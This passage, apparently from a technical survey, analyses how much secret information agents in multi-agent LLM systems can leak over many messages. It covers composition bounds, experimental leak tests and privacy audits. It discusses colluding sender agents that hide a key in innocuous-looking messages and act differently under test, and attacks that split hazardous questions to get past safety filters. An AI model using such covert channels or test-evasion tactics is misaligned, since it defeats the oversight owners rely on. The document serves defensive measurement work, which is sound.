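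The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent, but the argument for the plain sum also works for related secrets, provided an agent's output depends on later agents' secrets only through the earlier ones. A more important assumption is that agents influence one another only through the outputs they pass along. Agents that share files or a memory store can easily break this assumption. Suppose two agents can read the same random bit R in a shared task file. The first outputs R XOR S₁, which on its own reveals nothing about S₁. The second uses R to recover S₁ and outputs it. Neither output reveals anything about the secret of the agent that produced it, so both local bounds are zero, yet the final output reveals S₁ completely.

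The theorem also applies only to a single pass through the pipeline and a reader who sees just the final output. If someone can read the intermediate outputs or watch many passes, the owner has to use the chain rule instead and count everything that person sees.

### Several receivers who pool what they learn

If the sender gives R to one agent and R XOR S to another, neither learns anything about S, but together they know it. Separate bounds for each receiver therefore don't limit what the two can learn by combining their messages.

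*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies a more ordinary version, in which an adversary questions several agents, gets a harmless-looking answer from each, and infers a private fact from the combination. In one defence it proposes, the agents discuss a query and vote on whether to block it. This makes sense because no agent can judge the risk from its own answer alone.

The owner can bound the leak to a group by treating the group as one receiver. This means merging everything its members receive into one transcript, in order, and bounding each message's leak given all the earlier messages, whoever received them. Suppose ten receivers get 1,000 messages each, and every message in the merged transcript has a bound of 0.0072 bits. The group can then learn at most 72 bits. The limit for a single receiver is also 72 bits, not 7.2, because a message that repeats what the others already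 have adds nothing to the merged transcript but can tell its recipient a great deal. The owner can use separate bounds instead of the merged transcript only if the messages are independent given the secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) uses the same condition in its composition rule for maximal leakage, which was developed for adversaries with several sources.

Receivers can store their messages and compare them later, so they don't need to be in contact during the exchange. Unless something prevents this, the group should include every agent that could ever reach the others or storage they share.

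### When the sum is too high

The total leak cannot exceed the secret's entropy, H(S), so the limit is the smaller of b₁ + … + bₙ and H(S). For the key, H(S) is 128 bits.

The sum also overstates the leak when messages repeat one another, as when all 10,000 hints concern one yes/no answer. Wu and colleagues show that with repeated, independent hints, the remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially. At 55% accuracy, it eventually halves about every 138 messages. In an intermediate case, a sender that cycles evenly through the 128 key bits gives about 78 hints on each. This leaks a little over 50 bits rather than 72, because later hints partly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

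The chain rule is exact, so the excess comes from assuming that every message leaks the maximum. An owner who could prove that the bounds shrink over the exchange would get a much smaller total. Zamani and colleagues work through several such schedules, including one in which the bound on message t is proportional to 1/t. If the first bound is 0.0072 bits, 10,000 messages would then leak at most about 0.07 bits in total. But the owner would have to enforce that decline, because a sender that has repeated itself for 5,000 messages can still leak a new part of the key in the next one.

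### Checking a claimed per-message bound

A claim such as "each message leaks less than 0.01 bits" leaves several things open:

- Does the bound hold given all earlier messages? If it describes messages read alone, the claimant also has to show that they are independent given the secret.
- What did the receiver know at the start? Shared keys, shared files and a common random source all belong in the calculation.
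- What was measured? Mutual information adds by the chain rule, but decoder advantage doesn't, and differential privacy has composition rules of its own.
- What counts as a message? Timing, attachments, tool calls and the decision to stop can all depend on the secret.
- Does the figure hold late in the exchange? A test of the first ten messages says little about message 9,000, when the sender has a long history to build on.
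- Is the secret fixed or fresh each time, and does the bound cover all of it? A small bound for one balanced attribute may not apply to a key, or to the same attribute once the receiver has partly guessed it.
- Could several receivers compare what they got? If so, the bound has to hold for their merged transcript.
- Does the claim rest on the messages looking normal? Then it isn't a bound on leakage at all, however closely the distributions match.

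## What differential privacy's composition theorems add

The chain rule adds per-message bounds but doesn't supply them, and it limits only the average leak. Statisticians faced a similar problem when publishing figures from confidential records, because each figure could reveal a little about a person and the number of published figures grew over the years. Their solution was differential privacy, a guarantee that changing the protected data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Its composition theorems combine the guarantees for individual outputs into one for all the outputs together. For 10,000 messages at 55% accuracy, the theorems give totals too large to rule out any amount of leakage. The guarantee for a single message is more useful because it converts into a bound in bits, which the chain rule can add.

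### Neighbouring secrets

A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets x and x′ and any set of outputs A,

Pr[M(x) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ A].

In a survey, neighbouring datasets differ in one person's record. When one sender holds one secret, it is natural to count any two values of the secret as neighbours and treat the message as the output. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) studies this version, called local because people randomise their own data before handing it over. In the running example, the receiver gets the hint "1" with probability 55% if the hidden bit is 1 and 45% if it is 0, so ε = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. One message can therefore multiply the odds of one key against another by at most e^ε, or about 1.22.

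That limit doesn't depend on what the receiver believed beforehand, whereas the 0.028-bit bound for the fixed message format failed once the receiver had partly guessed the answer. But the bound on ε must still hold given the earlier messages, or the guarantees don't add. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) illustrates this with a variant of the XOR pair.

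The meaning of ε depends on which inputs count as neighbours. Suppose a vendor counts two keys as neighbours only if they differ in a single bit. Two keys can differ in all 128 bits, and the guarantee for such a pair is 128 times weaker, so an ε of 0.20 becomes 25.6. Documents raise the same problem. Cuff and Yu consider a database whose entries are all equal and whose average is published with a little noise. The noise hides one entry from a person who knows all the others, but anyone can read the common value off the average. An agent's files may likewise contain the same password in several places, so a guarantee about changing one file gives the password little protection.

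### Adding up ε

Under basic composition, if each of k messages has a guarantee of ε, the whole transcript has a guarantee of kε, which is 20 for 100 messages in the example. The receiver's odds would shift that far only if all 100 hints pointed the same way, and the chance of 100 correct hints in a row is about 10⁻²⁶.

In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved that a small permitted chance of failure, δ′, buys a smaller total. Their advanced composition theorem gives

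ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

To see where the two terms come from, consider the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the factor by which a message shifts the odds towards the true value. In the example it is +0.20 for a correct hint and −0.20 for a wrong one. Correct hints are only slightly more common, so the average is 0.02, a tenth of the maximum. Dwork and colleagues show that the average loss never exceeds ε(e^ε − 1), and the second term is k times that limit. The first term is a margin for luck. They derive it from Azuma's inequality, which doesn't require independent messages, so the theorem also covers a receiver that adapts its requests to what it has already seen. (If the owner also wants to choose each ε along the way, the theorem needs extensions known as privacy filters and odometers.)

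With δ′ set to one in a million, advanced composition gives 100 messages a total ε of 15, compared with 20 from basic composition. Both totals are too large to protect the answer to a yes/no question, since even at 15, even odds could become e¹⁵ to one, or over three million to one. Both give meaningful limits for a random 128-bit key, but basic composition gives the better one. It limits the receiver's chance of guessing the key to about 10⁻³⁰. Advanced composition has the smaller ε, but the receiver's chance can include the whole of δ′, so the limit is one in a million.

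Over 10,000 messages, basic composition gives a total ε of about 2,007, and advanced composition gives about 551. A receiver that starts with a blind guess at the key must improve its odds by a factor of 3 × 10³⁸ to reach even odds. Advanced composition can't rule this out, because it allows an improvement of up to e⁵⁵¹, a number with 240 digits. The basic bound stops ruling out even odds after about 440 messages, and the advanced bound after about 1,180. For comparison, *Private PoEtry* (2026), which applies differential privacy to text generation, says that ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ 10⁻⁵ are generally preferred.

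By this standard, the transcript can give the key no useful protection even though the chain rule still leaves the receiver 56 bits short of it. Differential privacy measures how well a receiver can tell two particular secrets apart. If the 10,000 hints cover all the bits of the key, a receiver that already knows the key is one of two that differ in every bit can tell which with near certainty. A receiver that has to find the key among 3 × 10³⁸ candidates needs much more information.

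We can also work backward from a total ε of 1 over 10,000 messages. With the same δ′, each message can have an ε of about 0.0018, which corresponds to a decoder that is right about 50.05% of the time. Under basic composition, the limit per message would be an ε of 0.0001, or a decoder that is right 50.0025% of the time. At 50.05%, the whole exchange leaks about 0.006 bits. This limit is far stricter than the owner of a random key needs, but it suits an owner whose secret is a yes/no decision and who wants the receiver's odds to stay within a factor of e.

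### Concentrated differential privacy and bits

Most of the 551 comes from the second term, 446, where the theorem uses 0.045 as a limit on the average loss per message. The true average is 0.020. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, reduce this waste with a definition that tracks the whole spread of the privacy loss, not just its maximum. They call it zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every α > 1,

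D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα.

D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and gives more weight to rare, revealing outputs as α grows. Roughly, the condition requires large privacy losses to be no more likely than under a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

Any ε-differentially private procedure satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. In the example, ρ is 0.0201 per message, and the fit is close, since the loss of one message has a mean of 0.0201 and a variance of 0.0399. The values of ρ add across messages, so 10,000 messages have a total ρ of 201. Bun and Steinke convert this back to an ordinary guarantee with ε′ = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which gives an ε′ of 307.

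No method could do much better. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2015), Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath worked out exactly how guarantees degrade over k adaptive interactions. The running example is a worst case for its ε, so its exact total can be calculated from the probabilities of getting different numbers of correct hints.

| Messages | Basic | Advanced | Through zCDP | Exact |
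|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 2,007 | 551 | 307 | 295 |

All the totals except the basic ones allow a failure probability of one in a million.

Bun and Steinke also show that when any two values of the secret count as neighbours, the mutual information between the secret and the output is at most ρ nats. In the example, this bound is 201 nats, or about 290 bits, for the whole transcript, while the exact calculation gives 72 bits.

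The factor of four arises because ρ limits the distance between two message distributions, one for each value of the hidden bit, while mutual information measures how far each distribution lies from their average, which is what the receiver expects before it knows the bit. The average is halfway between the two, and for weak signals the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so half the distance gives a quarter of the divergence. Cuff and Yu describe the same relationship geometrically, with capacity as the radius of a ball that contains all the message distributions. A bound on the distance between any two distributions also bounds the radius, but loosely.

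Local differential privacy allows a tighter conversion. Kairouz and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for small ε, a message carries at most about ε²/8 nats. The leakiest procedure splits the possible secrets into two groups whose probabilities are as close to equal as possible, then reports the right group with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For an ε of 0.20 that probability is 55%, so the message in the running example leaks essentially as much as this guarantee allows.

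Their result holds for ε below a threshold that depends on the receiver's prior beliefs, which change with every message. A short argument removes this restriction from the upper bound. Any given message multiplies the probability of each candidate secret by some factor, and differential privacy keeps the logarithms of these factors within an interval of width ε. A quantity confined to such an interval has a variance of at most ε²/4. The information gained from the message equals half a variance of this kind, whatever the receiver believed beforehand, and so is at most ε²/8. By the chain rule,

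I(S; Z₁, …, Zₖ) ≤ kε²/8 nats, or about 0.18kε² bits.

For the example, this gives 73 bits, almost the same as the exact figure. If every message has a guaranteed ε, given the earlier messages, the owner can use this sum directly.

It is best to convert privacy guarantees to bits before composing them. The 2011 paper *Lower bounds in differential privacy* proves that, for a database with many entries, an (ε, δ) guarantee, the form that advanced composition produces, puts no effective limit on what a transcript reveals about the whole database, even when δ is exponentially small. For a single 128-bit key, a one-in-a-million chance of revealing everything leaks only 0.000128 bits on average, but a total ε of 551 is still too large to give a useful limit.

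A small bound in bits does not guarantee a small ε. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) constructs a procedure whose mutual information approaches zero while its ε goes to infinity. A simpler example is the sender that reveals one bit of the key in every 138th message. Its ε is infinite because some of its messages would be impossible if that bit were different. Cuff and Yu show that a bound of I nats, if it holds for every prior belief, implies a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = √(2I). For 0.0050 nats, δ is 0.1. The δs also add across messages, so after ten messages the total reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the leak.

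### The leak does not grow like √k

Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, introduces advanced composition as a theorem in which ε "increases only with the square root of the number of stages". The number of leaked bits can grow faster than that. In the example, 100 times as many messages leak 100 times as many bits, rather than ten times as many, which raises the total from 0.72 bits to 72.

The formula for ε′ has a square-root term and a linear term in k, the number of messages. At an ε of 0.20, the linear term becomes the larger of the two after about 560 messages. Dwork and colleagues state the square-root behaviour only for k below 1/ε², which is 25 messages here. From 100 to 10,000 messages, the total ε rises about 37-fold, from 15 to 551.

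The leak in bits grows in proportion to the number of messages, even where ε′ grows with the square root. With an ε of 0.0018 per message, going from 2,500 to 10,000 messages roughly doubles the total ε, from 0.49 to 1, but quadruples the leak, from about 0.0015 to 0.006 bits. The √k term allows for an unlucky run of hints, and such chance deviations grow with the square root of the number of messages. Mutual information is an average, so equal contributions add up. The square-root law for covert communication comes instead from the sender's need to escape detection.

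### Who supplies the randomness

The probabilities in the definition of differential privacy come from the procedure's own random choices. A statistics office can choose its noise and check the code that adds it. A language model's text is also partly random, but that randomness doesn't give its messages an ε.

At each step the model assigns a score, or logit, to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts them into probabilities and draws one token. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) explains that this sampling process has the same form as the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. But the mechanism's privacy guarantee depends on how far a change in the protected data can move the scores. Raw scores have no theoretical limit, so a change in the secret can take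 a token from nearly impossible to nearly certain.

Researchers can estimate ε from samples, but the estimate doesn't guarantee that the true ε is no larger. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) prompts GPT-2, a small, old model, with two versions of a cybersecurity incident database and asks for the most common type of attack. The experiment draws 250 responses for each of three lengths, at temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, and takes the largest log ratio between the two sets of response frequencies. It tests only one of the pairs of databases that the definition of differential privacy covers. The calculation also adds a small constant to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 1, the estimate can't exceed about 5.5, even when a response is certain under one database and impossible under the other.

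A colluding sender chooses its own output, so it can behave randomly in a test and deterministically afterwards. Any valid ε therefore has to come from a component outside the sender, using random numbers that neither the sender nor the receiver can predict. If the sender can reject a draft and get another, the guarantee for a single draft no longer applies. A component that randomises only text gives no guarantee about timing, attachments or tool calls.

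### The cost in usefulness

A trusted sampler can supply the missing limit by clipping every score to a fixed range and setting the temperature to twice the width of that range divided by the desired ε. The guarantee then holds even if the sender picks its scores maliciously. But once the scores are divided by the temperature, those of any two tokens differ by at most ε/2. Suppose a message has 100 tokens and a total ε of 0.20, so each token gets 0.002. The most likely token is then at most 0.1% more likely than the least likely one, and with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the message is gibberish.

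*InvisibleInk* (2025) reports the same tension in generating synthetic text from private documents, where the text degenerates unless the clipping range is large. Averaging the scores over many documents reduces the noise each one needs, but an owner with a single secret can't do this. *InvisibleInk* also compares the scores a model gives with and without a private medical record in its context. The differences have about a tenth of the spread of the scores, so clipping only the differences loses much less.

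To protect an agent's secret, this approach would start from a model that sees the task but not the secret, and let the sender adjust that model's scores slightly. For the same 100-token message at temperature 1, the sender could move each score by at most 0.0005, which would change any token's probability by at most about 0.1%. The text would remain fluent, but it would be almost the same as what the model would have written without the sender's adjustments. If that text is good enough for the task, the owner could get a stronger guarantee by never giving the sender the secret.

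Cuff and Yu raise the general form of this objection against "free-lunch privacy", which treats any two databases as neighbours. The output then carries at most ε nats about the data as a whole, so nothing useful can get through. The objection is weaker when the protected data is only a key or a password, since the message can still carry plenty of information about the rest of the task. It applies in full when the legitimate content depends on the secret, for example when a patient's diagnosis determines the right clinic.

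In the fixed format with 16 routes, protecting the secret can make the messages much less useful. Suppose the correct route depends on the secret, and a gate protects it with randomised response, sending the true route with probability e^ε/(15 + e^ε) and otherwise one of the other 15 at random. At an ε of 0.20, the receiver gets the correct route 7.5% of the time, compared with 6.25% by guessing. For the receiver to get it 90% of the time, ε must be about 4.9 per message. At that ε, ε²/8 is more than four bits, which is the most that a choice among 16 routes can carry even without the gate.

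### Applications to language models

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to bound how much a model's answers reveal over many questions. The threat is a user who wants a forbidden answer and asks a series of harmless-looking questions whose answers each supply part of it. The model isn't colluding with anyone.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, chosen because a safety filter flagged them. A small attacking model split each question into sub-questions, sent them to a larger model behind the filter, and combined the replies. The attack's score was the rise in the attacker's confidence in the right answer, weighted by its final confidence. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting scored 0.95 on biology, against 0.43 for a method that rewrites a prompt until the model gives a direct answer. With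 Llama-8B, the scores were 0.59 and 0.28. Of the four comparisons, only chemistry with Mistral-7B was not statistically significant. An attack typically took six exchanges, and splitting triggered the filter at most 0.34 times per attack on average.

Glukhov and colleagues then define a limit on expected leakage over k exchanges. If each reply on its own leaks at most ε (here an amount of information, not the ε of differential privacy), they bound the total by kε plus a term for how strongly the replies depend on one another once the hidden answer is known. For the XOR pair, this extra term accounts for the whole leak. The term disappears if the replies are independent given the hidden answer. That assumption may be reasonable for a model that answers questions straightforwardly, but not for a sender that coordinates its messages.

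The proposed defence passes each reply with probability t and otherwise returns an empty string. It sets t to the permitted leak divided by the largest leak any single reply could cause, and the model's usefulness falls to the same fraction t. Nobody knows how to compute that largest leak for an ordinary model, since it covers every possible question and every prior belief. For a colluding sender with a 128-bit key, it is 128 bits, because one message can contain the whole key. To limit the average leak to 0.0072 bits per message, the defence could pass only one message in about 17,700, so an exchange of 10,000 messages would typically contain one real message or none.

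Later work has made more progress on the attack than on bounding the leakage. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) defines a game in which an adversary sends k queries to a model that holds private context, and uses the innocent replies to infer the answer to one yes/no question about that context. The adversary can study the leak beforehand on a public copy of the model, so the victim never sees the practice queries. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tests a defence against leaks that span several agents, in which the agents reason about what an adversary may be trying to learn. This reduces leakage but lowers ordinary performance more than having the agents vote does, and neither defence provides a differential privacy guarantee with a stated ε.

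Recent systems that use ε mostly rely on basic composition. *Private PoEtry* divides the total by the maximum number of tokens in a response when it uses the simple method. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) splits a fixed total between several protected values, giving larger shares to those with more influence. *Profile-DP* (2026), which compares methods for releasing a user's profile to a language model, shows that "total ε" doesn't always mean the same thing. Most of the methods it lists divide the total across all the values and tokens, but one applies the full amount to each value, so a profile with ten values has a true total ten times the stated one. A budget that renews every day poses a similar problem, because it doesn't limit the total over the life of a key.

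The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls accounting for a privacy budget across a whole agent session an open problem. It finds only a few mechanisms that address leakage that builds up over a session, and rates them among the least mature.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found no evidence of sustained accumulation, but it counted whole values that an agent disclosed, so it would miss smaller leaks. At 0.0072 bits per message, for example, 20 messages leak about a seventh of a bit. The experiment followed 970 runs of multi-agent systems for up to 20 steps and recorded when each protected value first came out. Of 311 first disclosures through the agents' behaviour, 188 came between the first and third steps, which might suggest that the problem is smaller than the theorems imply. However, the last ten steps produced 69 new disclosures, compared with only 19 in the five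 steps before them.

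## Estimating the leakage by experiment

Few agents come with a proof of how much a message can leak, so the owner of a secret must often rely on test results. In a typical test, someone gives the sender a random secret and trains a decoder, a program that guesses the secret from the messages. A decoder that reliably beats chance proves that the channel leaks. If the decoder does no better than chance, the test may have been too short. A leak too small to detect in 1,000 test messages can be large over 10,000 real ones.

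### What a result at chance leaves open

Suppose a decoder guesses one fair bit from each of N test messages and gets exactly half of them right. Its true accuracy may still be above 50%, if it was unlucky in the test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how unlucky it can plausibly have been. The chance that the observed accuracy falls short of the true accuracy by d or more is at most e^(−2Nd²). Setting this equal to α, the permitted chance of error, gives the largest advantage the test leaves open:

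d = √(ln(1/α)/(2N)).

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), a test of 1,000 messages cannot rule out an advantage as large as 3.9 percentage points, and a test of 10,000 messages cannot rule out one as large as 1.2 points.

In a symmetric channel, an advantage of d leaks about 2d²/ln 2 bits per message, so the test leaves open a leak of log₂(1/α)/N bits per message. If the per-message leaks add, the total that remains possible over T real messages is

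T · log₂(1/α)/N ≈ 4.3 · T/N bits.

After a clean test of 1,000 messages, an exchange of 10,000 could still leak 43 bits, a third of the 128-bit key. After a clean test of 10,000 messages, it could leak 4.3 bits. To rule out a leak of even one bit, the tester would have to test about 43,000 messages, more than four times as many as the agents will exchange.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that is somewhat looser than necessary. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, as the usual choice in privacy testing. For 500 correct guesses out of 1,000, it puts the true accuracy below about 52.7%. This lowers the bound on the leak from 43 bits to about 20, but the bound still grows in proportion to T/N.

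But a decoder rarely scores exactly half. Even when nothing leaks, it will score above 50% in about half of all tests. If it gets 510 out of 1,000 right, Hoeffding's inequality allows an advantage of up to 4.9 points, or 68 bits over 10,000 messages. To get a limit that holds for several decoders at once, a tester also has to divide α by the number of decoders. With 20 decoders, the factor of 4.3 becomes 8.6.

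N is the number of independent messages, ideally one from each of N episodes, each with a new secret. A thousand messages from ten episodes may reveal little more about the sender than ten messages would.

The rule also assumes that all guesses are equally reliable. If the receiver can recognise which messages are accurate, an advantage of 3.9 points can carry 0.077 bits per message, or about 770 bits over the exchange. A tester can look for this by letting the decoder abstain. With the sender that reveals one key bit outright in every 138th message, a decoder that has to guess every time will be right about 50.4% of the time over 1,000 messages, which looks like chance. A decoder that guesses only when confident might make seven guesses and get all seven right, which would happen by luck only once in 128 tests.

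These limits don't cover decoders that nobody tried. A shared code or key could let the real receiver read a signal that looks like noise to the tester. Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem in their fixed-format experiment by measuring how often the sender named the wrong route, rather than how well a decoder did. They then used a proof to convert that error rate into a bound that holds for every decoder. Where such a proof exists, a tester can learn more by counting errors than by training decoders.

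### Estimates that are too high or too low

A tester can also estimate mutual information without using accuracy. The simplest way is to make a table with a row for each value of the secret and a column for each type of message, count how often each combination occurs, and treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

This estimate is too high on average. Suppose the sender ignores a binary secret and picks at random among 16 types of message. In 1,000 samples, some types will happen to occur more often with a 0 and others more often with a 1. The formula counts every imbalance as information, whichever way it leans, so the errors don't cancel. For a table with r rows and c columns, the average excess is about

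(r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

Here that is 0.011 bits per message. Over 10,000 messages it would add up to 108 bits of false leakage, more than the 72 bits that really leak in the running example.

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts this excess. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* applies it to a two-by-two table that compares the bit a hidden encoder put into a message with the bit a decoder got out. For a table this small, the correction is only 0.0007 bits at 1,000 samples. If a defence makes the decoder give the same answer every time, the table has only one column, and both the correction and the estimate are exactly zero. The paper reports zero remaining leakage in text with all defences on, but this result covers only the paper's own test encoders.

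The correction removes the average error but not the scatter among estimates. With 16 message types and 1,000 samples, one test in 20 of a channel with no leak will still give a corrected estimate of at least 0.0072 bits, the size of the leak in the running example. With 10,000 samples, that threshold drops to 0.0007 bits.

Leakage is much harder to estimate when the messages are free text. If no two messages are identical, each column of the table contains a single observation, so every message seems to identify its secret perfectly. When the secret is a fair random bit, the estimate is then one full bit per message, even if the sender has never seen the secret. With 1,000 samples, the correction removes only 0.72 bits of this. The tester therefore has to sort the messages into a few types first, or replace them with the answers of a trained decoder. Either step can discard information,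 so the estimate may be too low.

Neural networks can estimate mutual information from raw text, but common methods also give values that are too low. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) uses one of these methods, InfoNCE, to score how much an agent's output reveals about a password or similar credential. InfoNCE trains a network to tell the matching secret from a set of wrong ones. With 16 wrong secrets, the score for a single turn can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, even if the output contains the entire password. The paper describes its estimator as a learned score, not a certified upper bound, and proposes other detectors for large leaks in a single turn. An owner who adds up these scores over a long exchange may find a slow leak, but can't treat a low total as proof that little has leaked.

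### Testing whole episodes

Some leaks appear only when the receiver reads several messages together, so a test also has to cover complete transcripts. A workable procedure follows.

1. Draw a fresh random secret for each episode, independently of the task, and give it to the sender.
2. In some episodes, draw a secret but don't give it to the sender. If a decoder seems to find the secret in these control runs, something in the test itself is producing the result.
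3. Run the secret and control episodes in random order, so that a change in the model or the server can't pass for a leak.
4. Let each episode run as long as it would in real use, and save everything the receiver gets, including arrival times and attachments.
5. Cut each transcript off after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 messages. Train a decoder for each length and score it on episodes it hasn't seen.
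6. Plot the total leakage, with its confidence limits, against the number of messages.

Long transcripts make a small leak easier to find, because a decoder can combine many weak hints. Suppose the sender in the running example cycles through the 128 key bits, and the decoder takes a majority vote on each. Guessing would get about 64 bits right, give or take six. The last column of the table below shows how many episodes are needed to distinguish the leak from chance in at least 90% of tests, at 95% confidence.

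| Messages read | Key bits guessed correctly | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.5 | about 1,100 |
| 100 | 69 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 1 |

These figures assume that the decoder knows which message belongs to which key bit. A real tester has to learn that from other episodes, which may take far more data. The tester can check the training method by adding an artificial leak of known size to ordinary transcripts and seeing whether the method finds it. If it misses an artificial leak of 0.0072 bits per message, its failure to find a real one is very weak evidence that none exists.

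The count of correct guesses also understates the leak. An accuracy of 81% on 128 bits corresponds to about 39 bits of information, but the full transcript contains a little over 50. The count gives a lower figure because it treats a vote of 50 to 28 the same as a vote of 40 to 38, even though the first is more trustworthy.

If the secret is a single yes/no answer, each episode gives one guess, and N in the test-size rule becomes the number of episodes. A result at chance over 1,000 episodes puts the leak for the whole exchange at no more than 0.0043 bits, for the decoder tested. The tester doesn't multiply this by T, because each guess already uses all the messages. At 10,000 messages per episode, the 1,000 episodes require ten million messages. A test of ten million separate messages would give the same limit, but only if the per-message leaks add. To exclude a five-point advantage on the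 final answer, the tester needs about 600 episodes.

On a plot with logarithmic scales, linear growth has a slope of 1 and square-root growth has a slope of ½. A curve may level off only because the secret is too short, since a test with a one-bit secret can never show more than one bit of leakage. The tester should repeat the test with a longer secret before concluding that the channel has stopped leaking. The curve is also weak evidence about exchanges longer than the longest episode, because the sender may change its behaviour later. If the sender can tell a test from real use, no number of test episodes will reveal what it does outside the test.

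### What privacy audits contribute

Researchers who test differential privacy have already worked on getting the most evidence from a few long runs, usually runs that train a model on confidential data. In a privacy audit, they create artificial records, called canaries, and randomly decide whether to add each one to the training data. They then try to work out from the trained model which ones were included. Older methods needed hundreds or thousands of training runs.

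Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do this with a single run. They flip a separate coin for each canary, so one run gives many guesses. The guesses aren't independent, because they all come from the same trained model, but Steinke and colleagues prove that differential privacy still limits how many can be right. If the guarantee is ε with no failure probability, then for r guesses,

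Pr[at least v are right] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

If the auditor sees more correct guesses than the claimed ε allows, the true ε must be higher. An audit of an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4 showed that the true value was at least 1.8.

A random 128-bit key works like a set of canaries, because each bit is a separate coin flip and one episode gives 128 guesses. If two keys count as neighbours when they differ in one bit, 104 correct guesses in the running example would show at 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.1. This would refute a vendor's claim that ε is 0.5 for the whole exchange.

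The audit's estimate is also far below the true ε. Each key bit gets about 78 hints, each with an ε of 0.20, so the true ε is about 15.7. The estimate is lower because an audit reflects only the outputs that occur in the test, whereas ε covers the worst possible output, which here is 78 hints that all agree.

Part of the gap comes from the analysis rather than the system. The 2023 method of Steinke and colleagues converts each canary's score into a guess of yes or no, or makes no guess. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. Its method adds up the small signals that a canary leaves at each training step, and models the totals with and without the canary as two normal distributions. On an image model with a theoretical ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with about 3.3 for the 2023 method and about 4.7 for a later refinement under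 the same conditions.

An auditor using the 2023 method might have concluded that the model was much more private than its proof guaranteed, when most of the difference came from the weakness of the audit. The newer method should work well for transcripts in which many small hints add up, since such sums tend towards a normal distribution. It would work much less well for a sender that occasionally reveals one bit outright. It also requires the auditor to see the signal from every step.

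Xiang and colleagues treat an audit as the transmission of bits, which makes the connection to covert channels explicit. Each random choice of what to include in the training data is a bit, the training run is a noisy channel, and the auditor is the receiver. If many bits arrive intact, the algorithm can't be as private as claimed. They also find that planting more bits in a single run gives the auditor enough confidence only under certain conditions.

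Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, explain when one run falls short. They give three algorithms that have no finite ε at all but can look almost private in a one-run audit. Each has a counterpart among senders:

- An algorithm that publishes one random record in full resembles a sender that reveals one of the 128 key bits. A decoder that guesses all 128 will be right about half the time, and one that abstains on the rest has only a single guess to show.
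- If an algorithm publishes everything with a small probability p and otherwise nothing, the best accuracy is ½ + p/2. A sender that reveals the whole key in one episode out of 1,000 would probably pass any test of a hundred episodes.
- When an algorithm publishes only the XOR of all its input bits, no one can guess any single bit better than chance. A sender could reveal many such combinations, and so leak many bits about the key, while a test of one key bit at a time found nothing.

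Keinan and colleagues call the last problem interference. Differential privacy assumes an adversary who knows everything except one record, while the one-run auditor must guess all the records at once. A tester can restore that knowledge by fixing 127 bits of the key, telling the decoder what they are, and randomising only the remaining bit, which the decoder can then work out from the XOR. But this again gives only one guess per episode, so a thorough test needs both kinds of run.

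Sometimes the tester can't plant a secret and has only logs of past episodes. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) studies the corresponding problem in model training. Its method compares data that a model did and didn't train on, and corrects for other differences between the two sets. Agent logs would need a similar correction. For example, the agents' tasks may differ for patients with a particular diagnosis, and a decoder could learn to recognise the tasks instead of a leak. Planting a random secret avoids this problem because the secret is unrelated to the task.

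Any audit gives a lower bound on ε, so it can refute a claimed guarantee but never confirm one. Audits are still useful to an owner who relies on a trusted component to add noise. Xiang and colleagues point out that faulty random seeds and floating-point arithmetic can undermine a guarantee even when its proof is correct, and an audit can catch such faults.

### Disclosure over 20 turns

Published experiments on long conversations between agents have mostly tested for a more visible kind of leak, in which a protected value appears in a message. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* gives the most detailed picture of how such leakage grows over time. It took 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, chose one protected value in each, and ran every scenario twice, changing only that value, for a total of 970 runs. A detector searched for exact copies and recognisable formats such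 as card numbers, and a language model then judged whether the remaining messages paraphrased the value.

Each run tracked one protected value. The share of runs in which it had been disclosed rose from 2.0% at turn 1 to 32.1% at turn 20.

| By turn | Share of runs with a disclosure | New disclosures per turn since the last check |
|---|---|---|
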